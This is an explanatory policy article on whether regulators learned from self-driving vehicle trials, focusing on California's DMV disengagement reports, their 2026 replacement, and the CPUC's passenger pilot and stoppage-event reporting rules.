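# Did regulators learn from autonomous vehicle trials and exemptions?

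## How self-driving trials are permitted, and what would count as learning

In a self-driving vehicle trial, a company runs automated vehicles on public roads under special permission. Since the early 2010s, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have granted such permission through testing permits, pilot programs, exemptions from vehicle standards and temporary laws. Officials often said that the technology was too new to regulate well and that trials would provide the facts for better rules later. More than a decade on, anyone can check whether that happened, mostly by tracing documents from the reports companies filed to the rules agencies wrote.

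Self-driving trials test the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) uses these levels. At Level 2, the car can steer and hold its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in limited conditions, and the driver must take over when those conditions end. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which it was designed. The robotaxis in Phoenix and Los Angeles are Level 4. A Level 5 vehicle would be able to drive anywhere, but none is on sale.

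### Who regulates what

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety and the states regulate driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover vehicle design and performance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to these standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. States license drivers, write traffic law and set insurance rules. A state may not set a different standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers.

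This division worked while the driver was a person. An ADS is both a driver and a vehicle part, and neither driver law nor vehicle law had a test for it. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, a 2017 paper from the research institute RAND, Fraade-Blanar and Kalra point out that a car could meet every federal standard, drive itself into a wall, and still be sold without an exemption. NHTSA would soon get it off the road, but the standards would not have helped the agency judge it. States moved to fill the gap, and 43 of them had passed some law on automated vehicles by February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

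California further divides the job between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which vehicles may run, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides which companies may carry passengers in them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, reports that the legislature allowed testing in 2012, the DMV issued the first testing rules in 2014, and the DMV allowed vehicles with no driver aboard onto the roads in April 2018. The two agencies' decisions sometimes conflict. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, run a commercial service around the clock. Days later Cruise cars began blocking emergency crews and stalling at intersections, one collided with a fire truck, and the DMV got the company to halve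 its fleet.

The office that receives information from a trial often can't write the rule, which affects what regulators can learn from the trial. A company testing in San Francisco files its reports with the state, but NHTSA has the power to set a national standard for the company's vehicle, and it has collected its own crash reports only since 2021.

### Four kinds of permission

A **testing permit** sets aside the assumption that a human does the driving. Under the 2018 rules, a company in California had to tell the DMV its operational design domain, train its test drivers, report crashes and file a yearly count of miles and disengagements (switches from automated to manual driving because the system failed or safety required it). Companies that wanted to charge passengers also needed a deployment permit. Until April 2026, the DMV's rules did not require crash or disengagement reports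 for vehicles in deployment, although crash data kept arriving.

Under a **passenger pilot**, the CPUC lets a company carry members of the public while the service is still on trial. It relaxes the rules on hired transport, which were written for vehicles with drivers. In return, it gets information about trips and passengers, while the DMV gets information about the vehicle.

An **exemption** from NHTSA lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year whose design doesn't meet a particular federal standard, for example because they have no mirrors or brake pedal. The manufacturer generally has to show that the design is at least as safe as one that meets the standard. Learning is one official purpose of exemptions, since one legal ground for granting them is that they make a new safety feature easier to develop or evaluate in the field. The cap limits this learning. Fraade-Blanar and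 Kalra point out that a small fleet exposes few people to danger but yields little evidence, so a regulator who wants firmer knowledge has to accept more risk. They propose raising the cap in stages, each time a fleet meets a safety threshold.

A **trial law with an expiry date** suspends part of the ordinary law for a fixed time, often in one place, and requires the government to evaluate the result before it extends, amends or drops the measure. Such laws are common in Europe. By 2018 the Netherlands had more than 50 statutes allowing experimental regulation, and under Dutch drafting guidelines officials should state the purpose of each experiment, its length and the rules it sets aside.

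In theory, the trial law comes closest to a scientific experiment. A government could raise the speed limit on some motorways, leave it alone on others and compare the two. In practice, trials have been much messier. The Netherlands deregulated dental prices as an "experiment" in 2012, but did so nationwide, which left no comparison group, and ended it early under political pressure. In 2019 France's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, reviewed some twenty years of French experiments. It found contradictory aims, badly drawn samples, and measures that the authorities had extended to general use before anyone had evaluated them. It also found that some experiments served only to support decisions already taken. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, notes that theory about temporary laws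 has flourished while empirical studies of them remain scarce.

### A test for learning

Bennear and Wiener's *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies* calls a process adaptive if it lets policy change over time in response to data. In the "intrinsic" kind, the adjustment needs no further decision from the regulator, as with a reserve of permits in a carbon market. In the "planned" kind, the regulator has to look at the evidence and act again. Self-driving trials are of the planned kind, so they lead to policy changes only if an official acts on the results. IRGC (2018), a risk-governance body, included autonomous vehicles in the program of a conference on adaptive regulation, alongside air quality and pharmaceuticals.

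*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives and found five in which the government had committed in advance to reopen a rule and had also made a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review. The best example was air pollution regulation. Congress ordered a fresh scientific review of each air standard every five years and paid for research on airborne particles. As the findings came in, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved its target from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres, and later to particles under 2.5.

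In all five programs, one body assessed the evidence and another decided what to do about the rule. In most of them, the pressure to reopen the rule came from outside the agency. That makes sense, because reopening its own rules takes scarce staff time and risks making an agency look weak. The paper also explains that little new evidence appears once a rule looks permanent, because nobody has much reason to pay for research on a question that seems settled.

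Some of the programs that McCray and colleagues excluded had changed rules without gathering new evidence. Others, including NHTSA's, had gathered evidence but left the rules unchanged. NHTSA actively studied the effects of its past safety standards, yet the staff interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used one of these studies to adjust a standard. This record is not encouraging, although it dates from before self-driving trials began in earnest.

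Crediting a trial with a rule therefore takes a chain of four steps:

1. The regulator collected the information.
2. Someone analysed it.
3. The regulator cited it as a reason for a rule.
4. The rule changed.

Any of these steps can fail. According to the California State Assembly, California's DMV knew about driverless cars stuck in live traffic lanes only from social media and the news, so it had no officially collected data to analyse. The data that investigators do have may also be too limited. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that after Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla failed to detect a truck, federal crash investigators could establish the failure but lacked the data to explain it. The car was not fully self-driving, but the problem would be the same for one that was. Citation is the easiest step to check, since American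 agencies publish their reasons along with their rules. The final step, change, can mean either stricter or looser rules. The EPA's reviews tightened some air standards and relaxed others, and a trial that led a regulator to scrap a useless requirement would count as much as one that led to a new ban.

This test gives too little credit to an agency that studies the data and sensibly leaves its rule unchanged, and it misses what officials learn in meetings but never write down. It also gives too much credit to an agency that decided first and looked for citations afterwards, which is roughly what the Council of State found French authorities doing. Guarding against that requires also asking whether the rule would have been the same without the trial. The answer cannot be known for certain, but the trial probably made little difference if a draft of the rule existed before the data came in,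 or if places without trials adopted the same rule.

By March 2026, NHTSA had finished only one rule on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. That rule, from 2022, adapted the crashworthiness standards to vehicles with automated driving systems and clarified terms that assumed a traditional design. But the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, had already reviewed the standards in 2016 and found that 33 of the 73 referred to a driver. A careful lawyer could have found most of the problems by reading the standards, without any trial driving, so the 2022 rule is weak evidence that NHTSA learned anything from trials.

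A regulator's learning can also be procedural or substantive. Procedural learning is about running the scheme, such as what an application should contain or which penalties work. Substantive learning is about what is dangerous on the road and how to measure it. An agency can become faster and better at processing permits without learning any more about danger. The DMV's April 2026 rules contain some of each kind. They let the department reduce a company's fleet or hours, where before it could only suspend or revoke the permit, and they require companies to report vehicles that get stuck in traffic.

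Learning can also stay within one company. Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, argues in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018) that governing this technology means asking who is learning, what they are learning and how. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign because small rounding errors had shut down its driving system. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the fix for the three vehicles affected. The company learned from the crash, but its software patch places no duty on any other firm. Unless a regulator turns the incident into a requirement or a test, the public can only hope that other firms have avoided similar errors.

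Cities don't seem to have done better. *Pilot project purgatory?* assessed automated vehicle pilots in American cities, using project documents and interviews with planners. It found little policy learning or iteration from one pilot to the next, and pilots whose goals had little to do with the city's own transport goals. In *On different lanes*, Stein, Fraske and Schippl compared trials in the German cities of Hamburg and Karlsruhe in 2026 and noted that researchers still know comparatively little about how the results of such experiments feed back into governance.

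### Stalling and capture

Two accusations come up whenever a trial ends without a rule, or with a rule that companies like. Both are hard to disprove unless someone first specifies what evidence would do so.

An agency is stalling if it puts off a rule by claiming to need more information when it already has enough to decide or is making no effort to get the rest. Slowness alone doesn't show stalling, because heavy public comment, scarce staff and data, and competing priorities also delay rules. The Congressional Research Service lists ten NHTSA rulemakings on automated vehicles that were still unfinished in March 2026. One of them, a general framework for ADS safety, opened in December 2020, and more than five years later the agency was still analysing public comments. To show that NHTSA was stalling, a critic would need to show that it had usable evidence by some date and gave the need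 for further trials as its reason to wait. The charge would fail if the agency's files showed that the evidence was missing or that a new administration had changed its priorities.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) offers a sound standard for identifying capture, which it defines as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Proving capture requires stating the public interest in a form that could turn out to be wrong, showing that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest, and showing that the industry pushed for that shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused a fair part of it. A rule that benefits companies is not proof of capture, because a regulator can help an industry by accident or because the public also gains.

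Their cautionary example is a letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would eventually adopt the railroads' view. The letter proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

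Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest as the purpose that lawmakers wrote into the statute. For NHTSA, that purpose is to reduce deaths, injuries and financial losses on the road, which critics can measure. Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent to establish capture, and they admit that this will miss some real cases. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public gets less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none, while under strong capture it would be better off if the policy were scrapped or replaced.

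It is hard to say what the self-driving industry wants from regulators, because companies' interests differ. A company whose vehicle has no steering wheel needs NHTSA to rewrite its standards or loosen the exemption. In 2017 the industry was pressing for a higher cap on exempt vehicles, and one proposal would have raised it to 100,000. A company that keeps the wheel and pedals, as most Level 4 operators have so far, already meets the standards and can operate for years without any federal rule on how well its system drives. Delay at NHTSA hurts the first company and may suit the second, so anyone alleging regulatory capture has to name the company and show what it asked for.

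## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

California opened its autonomous vehicle testing program in September 2014. Every year, the California DMV published the companies' disengagement reports, which counted how often test vehicles stopped driving themselves. These counts were the program's best-known product for more than a decade. In April 2026 the DMV abolished the reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

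### What companies had to file

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the version in force in 2024, counted failures of the technology as disengagements. It counted a test driver's takeover only when safe operation required "immediate manual control of the vehicle". If the car had no driver, turning off autonomous mode counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

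The reporting year ran from December to November, and the report was due on 1 January. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, chosen from six options such as "freeway", "street" and "parking facility". It also stated whether a driver was aboard and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode, and described the cause in language a non-technical person could follow. The report also listed how many miles each vehicle had driven autonomously in each month.

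This left the company to decide which takeovers safety had required. It did not have to report a driver switching to manual to park for lunch, but whether to report one braking for a cyclist the car might have seen was a matter of judgment. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that the DMV supplied no categories for causes, so the company also described those in its own words. The 2019 reports gave causes ranging from "incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants" to "too big rain", some of which appear in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*.

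### Miles per disengagement

Every year, journalists and researchers divided the miles each company reported by its disengagements, and "miles per disengagement" became an unofficial ranking of the industry. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove 1.45 million miles in California in 2019 and reported 110 disengagements, or one every 13,182 miles. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) put both Waymo and Cruise at roughly one disengagement per 10,000 miles over the two years to November 2019.

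A hypothetical example shows what is wrong with the ranking. Firm A and Firm B use equally capable software that mishandles one in every 10,000 difficult situations, such as a left turn across traffic or a delivery van blocking the lane. Firm A tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over as soon as they feel uneasy, while Firm B tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait until they are sure something is wrong.

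| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles in the year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Difficult situations per mile | 5 | 0.5 |
| Difficult situations met | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Situations the software mishandles | 50 | 5 |
| Takeovers when the software would have coped | 450 | 5 |
| Disengagements reported | 500 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 200 | 10,000 |

Firm B looks fifty times better because its routes are easier, which accounts for a factor of ten, and its drivers are more patient, which accounts for a factor of five.

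Firm A can also improve its score without changing its software. It can replay its 450 unnecessary takeovers in simulation, find that the car would have coped, and conclude that safety didn't require them. It then reports 50 disengagements instead of 500, and its score rises from 200 miles to 2,000. Some companies probably reasoned this way, since in 2025 the DMV proposed requiring them to report disengagements even when a later simulation showed that the takeover was unnecessary.

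The reports gave firms bad incentives. Test drivers are there to catch the software's mistakes, but a firm worried about its disengagement rate had a reason to tell them to intervene less often. It also had a reason to drive easy miles in California and do its hard testing elsewhere, since the reports left out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. Nobody could tell from the reports whether a firm was doing any of this, because they gave the type of road but not how busy it was or what the firm had told its drivers.

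In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a press release on the disengagement reports for the year to November 2025, the California DMV warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But it publishes every company's miles and disengagements, so it should expect readers to calculate disengagement rates and compare them.

The reports also missed most of the driving that mattered to the public, because deployed vehicles were exempt. Permit holders logged a little over 9 million test miles in total in that last reporting year. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, and most of those must have fallen outside the reports. In its 2023–24 session, the California Legislature considered AB 3061, which would have required companies to report disengagements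 in deployment too, starting in July 2025, but the exemption stayed in place.

### What researchers found in the data

Academics did much of the public analysis, and they first had to clean up the files. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, converted the reports for 2014 to 2019 into a usable dataset because processing the originals was "cumbersome and time-consuming". One year's reports came only as PDFs. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) describes language-processing software that extracts causes from the companies' free-text descriptions. A drop-down list of causes on the form would have made that extraction largely unnecessary.

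The reports produced plenty of data. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* counted 5,326 entries from eleven companies between September 2014 and January 2017. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* summarizes a later analysis by Boggs and colleagues, which covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes. That is nearly 1,300 disengagements for every crash, so almost all disengagements happened without one. Boggs and colleagues found that the maturity of the technology and triggers such as hardware and software faults affected how likely disengagements were. The same paper reports that Lv and colleagues, who used major manufacturers' files, found that software problems were the most common cause.

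None of this shows that a company with fewer disengagements was safer. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) found a strong correlation between the number of accidents and the number of autonomous miles, but more driving brings more accidents however safe the cars are. Its more useful finding was that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control after an alert, with a similar spread across companies. Reaction times are directly relevant to any rule for Level 3 cars, which hand control back to a driver, but they appear only in the reports for 2015 to 2017.

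Dixit and colleagues also found that months with many system-initiated disengagements had many driver-initiated ones. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* takes this as a sign of how far drivers trusted the cars, but it could equally mean that the companies drove more in those months. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that system-initiated disengagements fell as companies gained experience, while drivers kept taking over at a high rate, and attributes this to a continuing lack of trust. But the same pattern would appear if the software had become worse at detecting its own mistakes and the drivers were rightly catching them. These two explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the reports don't contain enough information to choose between them.

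*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the general point that a company's disengagement rate can fall because its drivers have come to trust the car, or because the company has changed the threshold at which the system hands over, while the underlying system stays the same. Working out what had gone wrong would take the vehicle's logs, which the annual report didn't include.

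### How the DMV changed its mind

The DMV published a first draft of its new rules in August 2024. Earl Adams Jr., head of public policy at the self-driving truck company PlusAI, recalled in FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* that the draft still included disengagement reporting.

The formal proposal of 25 April 2025 would have expanded disengagement reporting. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports instead of annual ones, with standard categories for the type of disengagement. Companies would have had to report every disengagement except those planned as part of a test or caused by the car reaching the edge of its operating area. The department also defended the metric, saying that the reports pointed to situations that challenged the systems, that it would keep using them to discuss fixes with manufacturers,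 and that they would help summarize a company's testing when the company applied to go driverless.

This proposal would have addressed several of the researchers' complaints. Its standard categories would have made entries easier to compare, and it would have closed the simulation loophole. Companies would also have had more paperwork and, very likely, larger published totals.

Comments closed on 9 June 2025, and the DMV held a hearing in San Francisco the next day. On 3 December it released a revised text that omitted disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) attributes the idea of replacing them with reports of system failures to "stakeholders". The Final Statement more specifically describes these stakeholders as an industry "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". A further revision in January 2026 also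 omitted the reports, and the rules became final on 28 April.

The companies argued that drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons, especially in testing with a driver aboard, so disengagements are weak evidence of whether the system has failed. They also argued that disengagements had the weakest link to safety of the available measures of a system that stops driving, and that reporting them all would be a burden. Their argument is reasonable and overlaps with what independent researchers had been writing for years.

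The disengagement rule in force in 2024 covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the California DMV later wrote that it had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". That description much better fits the DMV's April 2025 proposal, which never took effect. Perhaps companies had been reporting more than the rule required. If not, the DMV repealed the rule partly because of problems with the broader proposal.

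### The replacements

The new rules replace one count with four kinds of data. Companies had 120 days from the rules' effective date to start reporting this data, or until late August 2026 if the rules took effect on 28 April.

The closest substitute for a disengagement is a **system failure**, formally a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines it as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Degraded performance also counts. In testing, the company reports a failure when it causes the test driver to take over. There is no numerical threshold. Monthly reports give each failure's time, its coordinates to four decimal places (about ten metres) and its cause, chosen from a fixed list that includes software,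 hardware, weather, construction, lost communication and the actions of other road users.

The DMV has in effect dropped the safety half of the old definition and kept only the half about failures. Suppose a car is working as designed but misjudges a cyclist's path, and the driver grabs the wheel. That was plainly a disengagement under the old rule, but now the company has to decide whether a misjudgment is a "malfunction". Private decisions of the same kind made the old reports hard to interpret.

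If the invented Firms A and B both report honestly, and mishandled situations count as failures, Firm A's total no longer includes its 450 nervous takeovers. It reports 50 failures, and Firm B reports 5. The change removes the effect of cautious drivers but not of hard routes, so Firm B still looks ten times better even though the two firms' software is identical.

**Hard braking** leaves the least to judgment. A company must report an event when three conditions hold:

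- the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph);
- it brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the force of gravity, for at least half a second;
- it is in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

The company also reports what kind of object the system had recognized, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing. Sudden braking matters because other drivers run into the back of automated cars. The Assembly's briefing cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

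The April 2025 draft had set the threshold at 0.5g with a drop of 7 mph in one second, so the force required has barely changed. The speed-limit condition is new. The DMV explained that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads, and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. But the condition excludes many streets where people walk and cycle. In a separate rule on trucks, the department associates speed limits of 25 mph or less with residential neighborhoods, school zones and urban cores. The braking reports, like the old disengagement reports, cover only vehicles in testing.

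An **immobilization** occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. There is no minimum duration. The company must report how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, the speed limit, what staff tried before a person took over, whether the vehicle blocked emergency crews or sat on rail tracks, and whether other vehicles in its fleet stopped at the same time. If a remote assistant gives the vehicle advice and it then drives off by itself, the stop doesn't count, however long it held up traffic. The reporting duty does extend to deployed vehicles.

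Companies must also report **miles travelled**, in both deployment and testing. Test mileage is now due every month, with driverless miles separate from those driven with a test driver aboard, and a company that did no testing must say so. Mileage allows the other counts to be expressed as rates. These rates don't account for the difficulty of the roads, so ranking companies by miles per system failure would repeat much of the old mistake.

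The DMV ended the old reports without requiring companies to file both kinds for a while. A year of overlap would have shown how many disengagements correspond to one system failure and let researchers connect the new figures to eleven years of earlier ones.

### Why it took more than a decade

Researchers had identified the main weaknesses long before the repeal. Published research had linked disengagements to drivers' trust by 2016, and *Safety Case Templates* explained in 2021 how a disengagement rate could improve while the system stayed the same. The DMV amended the reporting rule in 2018 and revised the form in 2020, but it kept the basic count both times.

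One likely reason is that the reporting rule set no date for a review, so nothing forced a decision. The reports measured safety poorly, but they were still useful to the DMV because they gave officials something to raise with each company. Companies could tolerate an annual report whose contents they partly controlled. The opposition that the DMV describes was to expanding the reports, and it succeeded within eight months of the formal proposal. If the DMV had not tried to change the old rule in 2025, companies might still be filing under it.

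Judged by the four steps from report to rule, there is little evidence that the DMV learned from the disengagement reports. The DMV collected the information, and outside researchers analysed it. The department first cited the reports as a reason for changing a rule when it repealed the requirement to submit them. Its explanation of the repeal relies on the companies' comments, not on any finding from the data.

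The replacements also draw little from the old reports. The definition of a system failure comes from SAE's terminology, and the DMV had already put it in the April 2025 draft for deployed vehicles. The braking threshold comes from research on human drivers and from insurers who use hard braking to score their customers. The research included a 2018 literature review that found thresholds clustering around 0.5g in cities.

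Immobilization reporting did come from the trials, but not from disengagement reports. The California DMV traces it to 2021 and 2022, when driverless cars became more common and the department began to hear of them stopping in the road, and to a federal investigation of Cruise that opened in December 2022. The department also says it based the new minimum test mileage for cars on earlier applicants' testing records. That is learning from trial data, though the useful figure was miles driven rather than disengagements.

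The DMV mainly learned that it had been collecting the wrong data. That was useful to learn, but it didn't require eleven years of reports. In the first year or two, the department could have asked each company for the logs of a few dozen randomly chosen takeovers and had engineers check how many had prevented a crash. This would have shown whether the number of takeovers measured danger at all.

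## California's passenger pilot and the stopped vehicles it did not count

A company that carries passengers in self-driving cars in California must report separately to the CPUC and the DMV. From 2018 the CPUC reports covered matters such as miles, waiting times and wheelchair access. Until 2025 they included no details of driverless cars that stopped in the street and stayed there, even when the cars blocked light rail lines or fire crews.

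### The two programs and their reports

The CPUC treats a robotaxi company as a charter-party carrier, the same legal class as a limousine service. In May 2018 it created a pilot program that let companies carry members of the public for free. In November 2020 it added a deployment program that let them charge fares. Each program has one permit for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without. Cruise got the first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and the first driverless deployment permit in June 2022.

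The commission originally meant the pilot to assess public interest in the service, according to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Every quarter, companies reported overall figures for miles driven, waiting times, the number of people in the cars and wheelchair-accessible rides. These figures help show whether people want the service, but not where or when a car got into difficulty.

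The deployment reports had much more detail on trips. Each trip had its own row, including trips the company failed to provide, with the time, mileage, vehicle identification number, and location by zip code and census tract. Companies reported incidents separately, as quarterly totals of collisions, citations, assaults, harassment claims, payouts, and pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb. Staff could see how many citations a company had received, but not whether they clustered at one intersection or time of the week.

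Neither program required companies to give details about cars that stopped when they should have been moving. A company had to count a passenger let out two feet from the curb, but it had to report a car stopped across light rail tracks for half an hour only if the stop led to something like a collision, a citation or a complaint. Even then, the company would only add it to a quarterly total.

This omission was understandable in 2018, when California had very few driverless cars on its roads, but it became much harder to defend as the fleets grew. Before December 2022, companies together averaged fewer than 10,000 driverless passenger miles per quarter. They reported more than 138,000 in the quarter that began that month, 672,000 in the summer of 2023, over a million from September to November 2023, and more than two million by the spring of 2024. If the cars had kept stalling at the same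 rate per mile, stalls would have risen about a hundredfold in a year, and the state's regular reports would not have shown the increase.

### What San Francisco could see

San Francisco's two transport agencies had objected to the fare-charging program early on. In SFMTA's *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, they asked the CPUC to rehear its 2020 decision. When driverless cars began stalling in traffic, the agencies compiled their own record from emergency calls and reports from the street. In August 2023, the Teamsters (2023), a union campaigning for a law requiring human operators, put the city's count at nearly 70 safety incidents over the preceding year.

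The city's evidence showed that the problem existed and whom it affected, but it was much weaker on how common the problem was. A car that blocks a fire engine generates a report, but a car that freezes on an empty street at 3 a.m. probably doesn't. The city also couldn't tell from its count whether the cars were improving. If it had heard of 10 stalls one year and 70 the next, while driverless mileage rose a hundredfold, the cars would have been stalling far less often per mile, unless the city was missing most of the stalls. It had no way to know whether it was, but the companies' own logs could have settled this.

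The CPUC did take the city's complaints seriously. On 25 May 2023 Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner in charge of the proceeding, issued a ruling that acknowledged incidents in which driverless cars had blocked traffic, interfered with public transit or impeded first responders. She asked what further data the commission needed, and invited offers of relevant data from cities. The ruling came with a proposal from the commission's staff, who wanted:

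- pilot participants to file the same detailed reports as deployment participants;
- detailed collision reports, modeled on the DMV's form;
- monthly figures for trips and miles;
- a report each time a car entered a "minimal risk condition", the low-risk state it falls back on when the driving system fails.

A car in a minimal risk condition usually stops, ideally after pulling over but sometimes in a traffic lane. The staff wanted the date, place and cause of every such event, how long the company took to respond and what happened to any passengers.

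### The approvals of August 2023

On 10 August 2023, eleven weeks after the staff made this proposal, the commission authorized Waymo and Cruise to go ahead with their driverless services. The proposal had not yet been adopted.

The CPUC's draft *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC's Application* (2023) based the approval on the company having met the requirements of the 2020 decision and filed a complete application, including a plan for passenger safety. Opponents sued and lost because the court found that the application satisfied the criteria the commission had already set, according to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary of the case by the law firm Perkins Coie.

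The commission had written those criteria before any driverless car in the state had a permit to carry a paying passenger. A company that had invested because of them could fairly expect the commission not to change them partway through the trial. But keeping them meant that the decision to let the trial grow depended mostly on whether the paperwork met a standard from 2020, and much less on what had happened on the street since. The commission could have avoided this by including a performance test in the 2020 decision, such as a maximum number of stalls per 10,000 miles, which would also have required it to collect data on stalls.

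CPUC staff could already ask companies for extra data case by case, but the agency later acknowledged that these requests were less efficient than regular reports and gave the public less information. There were no regular stoppage reports in August 2023, or two months later when a Cruise car seriously injured a pedestrian.

### What companies have to report since 2025

The commission adopted a revised version of the staff proposal on 7 November 2024, in Decision 24-11-002. The decision replaced the quarterly incident totals with a record of each incident, giving the time, coordinates and vehicle involved. Companies also had to send the commission the full text of the crash reports they file with NHTSA.

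The main new concept was the **stoppage event**, in which a car stops, can't proceed without outside help, and stays there for a set time. Outside help includes advice from a remote worker or someone coming to fetch the car. The time is measured from when the car stops, even if the stop was routine at first, until it moves again. Ordinary waits at traffic lights and stops to pick up passengers don't count.

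Companies include stops of 30 seconds or more in fleet-wide monthly figures, such as the median time to get a car moving and the share of cars that someone had to remove by hand. They must report each stop of two minutes or more separately, stating whether the car was blocking a travel lane, a bike lane, a crosswalk, an intersection, a transit vehicle or a fire station, and whether it stood within 7.5 feet of a rail line. They must also state whether a passenger was aboard and completed the ride, and how long staff took to arrive if they had to go to the car.

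This definition is broader than the definition of immobilization in the DMV's April 2026 rules. Four hypothetical stops show the difference. In each, a driverless car in passenger service stops in a traffic lane.

| What happens | In CPUC fleet figures | Own entry in CPUC report | DMV immobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car waits five minutes behind a parked truck, then drives around it unaided | No | No | No |
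| Car freezes for 90 seconds until a remote worker advises it | Yes | No | No |
| Car freezes for ten minutes until a remote worker advises it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car freezes for ten minutes until an employee drives it away | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two cases are the same for a bus driver stuck behind the car. The CPUC's version better measures the harm to other people, while the DMV's is closer to a count of the times the technology failed altogether. Companies now file both, so researchers can compare them.

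A company in the pilot must file the fuller deployment reports, including stoppages, in any quarter when it provides more than 300 passenger trips, or a little over three a day. Two of the four active pilot companies exceeded that number in the spring of 2024. Companies with fewer trips still file the old short report, and a company that carried no passengers only has to attest to that.

Companies had to submit their first stoppage data, in a simplified form, by 1 May 2025, and their first reports under the complete definition by 1 August 2025. The staff had proposed collecting such data more than two years earlier. San Francisco had asked the commission to make companies report all their earlier unplanned stops, but the new requirement covered only stops from January 2025 onward. The regular reports therefore contain no stoppage data for 2022 to 2024, when driverless service grew from a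 few thousand miles a quarter to a few million.

Some cars that passengers might take for robotaxis fall outside the reporting system. Tesla's Bay Area ride service has a human in the driver's seat and runs on an ordinary charter permit, which Electrek (2026) points out does not require the quarterly reports that Waymo and Zoox must file. This is legally consistent, because a CPUC official said in March 2026 that Tesla was not operating an autonomous vehicle service. But a regulator who wants to compare Tesla's approach with Waymo's will have trip and stoppage data only for Waymo.

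### The argument about burden

The companies and their trade association, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, opposed much of the staff proposal. San Francisco and the city's taxi workers supported the proposal but wanted it to go further.

The parties disagreed most sharply about which stops to count. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox pointed out that the DMV requires cars to have a minimal risk condition, so a car that enters one may be doing what it should. They wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. San Francisco replied that every call for remote assistance could be worth knowing about, even if many were harmless. The taxi workers also wanted reports of erratic driving. The commission did not settle on a definition between these positions until its final decision, which dropped the minimal risk condition as the trigger for reporting but kept stops that a remote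 worker resolves.

The companies also objected to fuller pilot reports as a burden, especially on firms that had no commercial service yet. They argued that detailed safety data had nothing to do with the pilot's purpose of assessing public interest. The CPUC had written that purpose in 2018, and six years later the companies were using it to argue against collecting better evidence. The CPUC answered that its regulation had to evolve with the industry and that the old pilot reports had been "insufficient" for staff to investigate and evaluate the service. It did compromise by changing the threshold in its draft from 300 miles to 300 trips, which is looser because most trips are longer than a mile.

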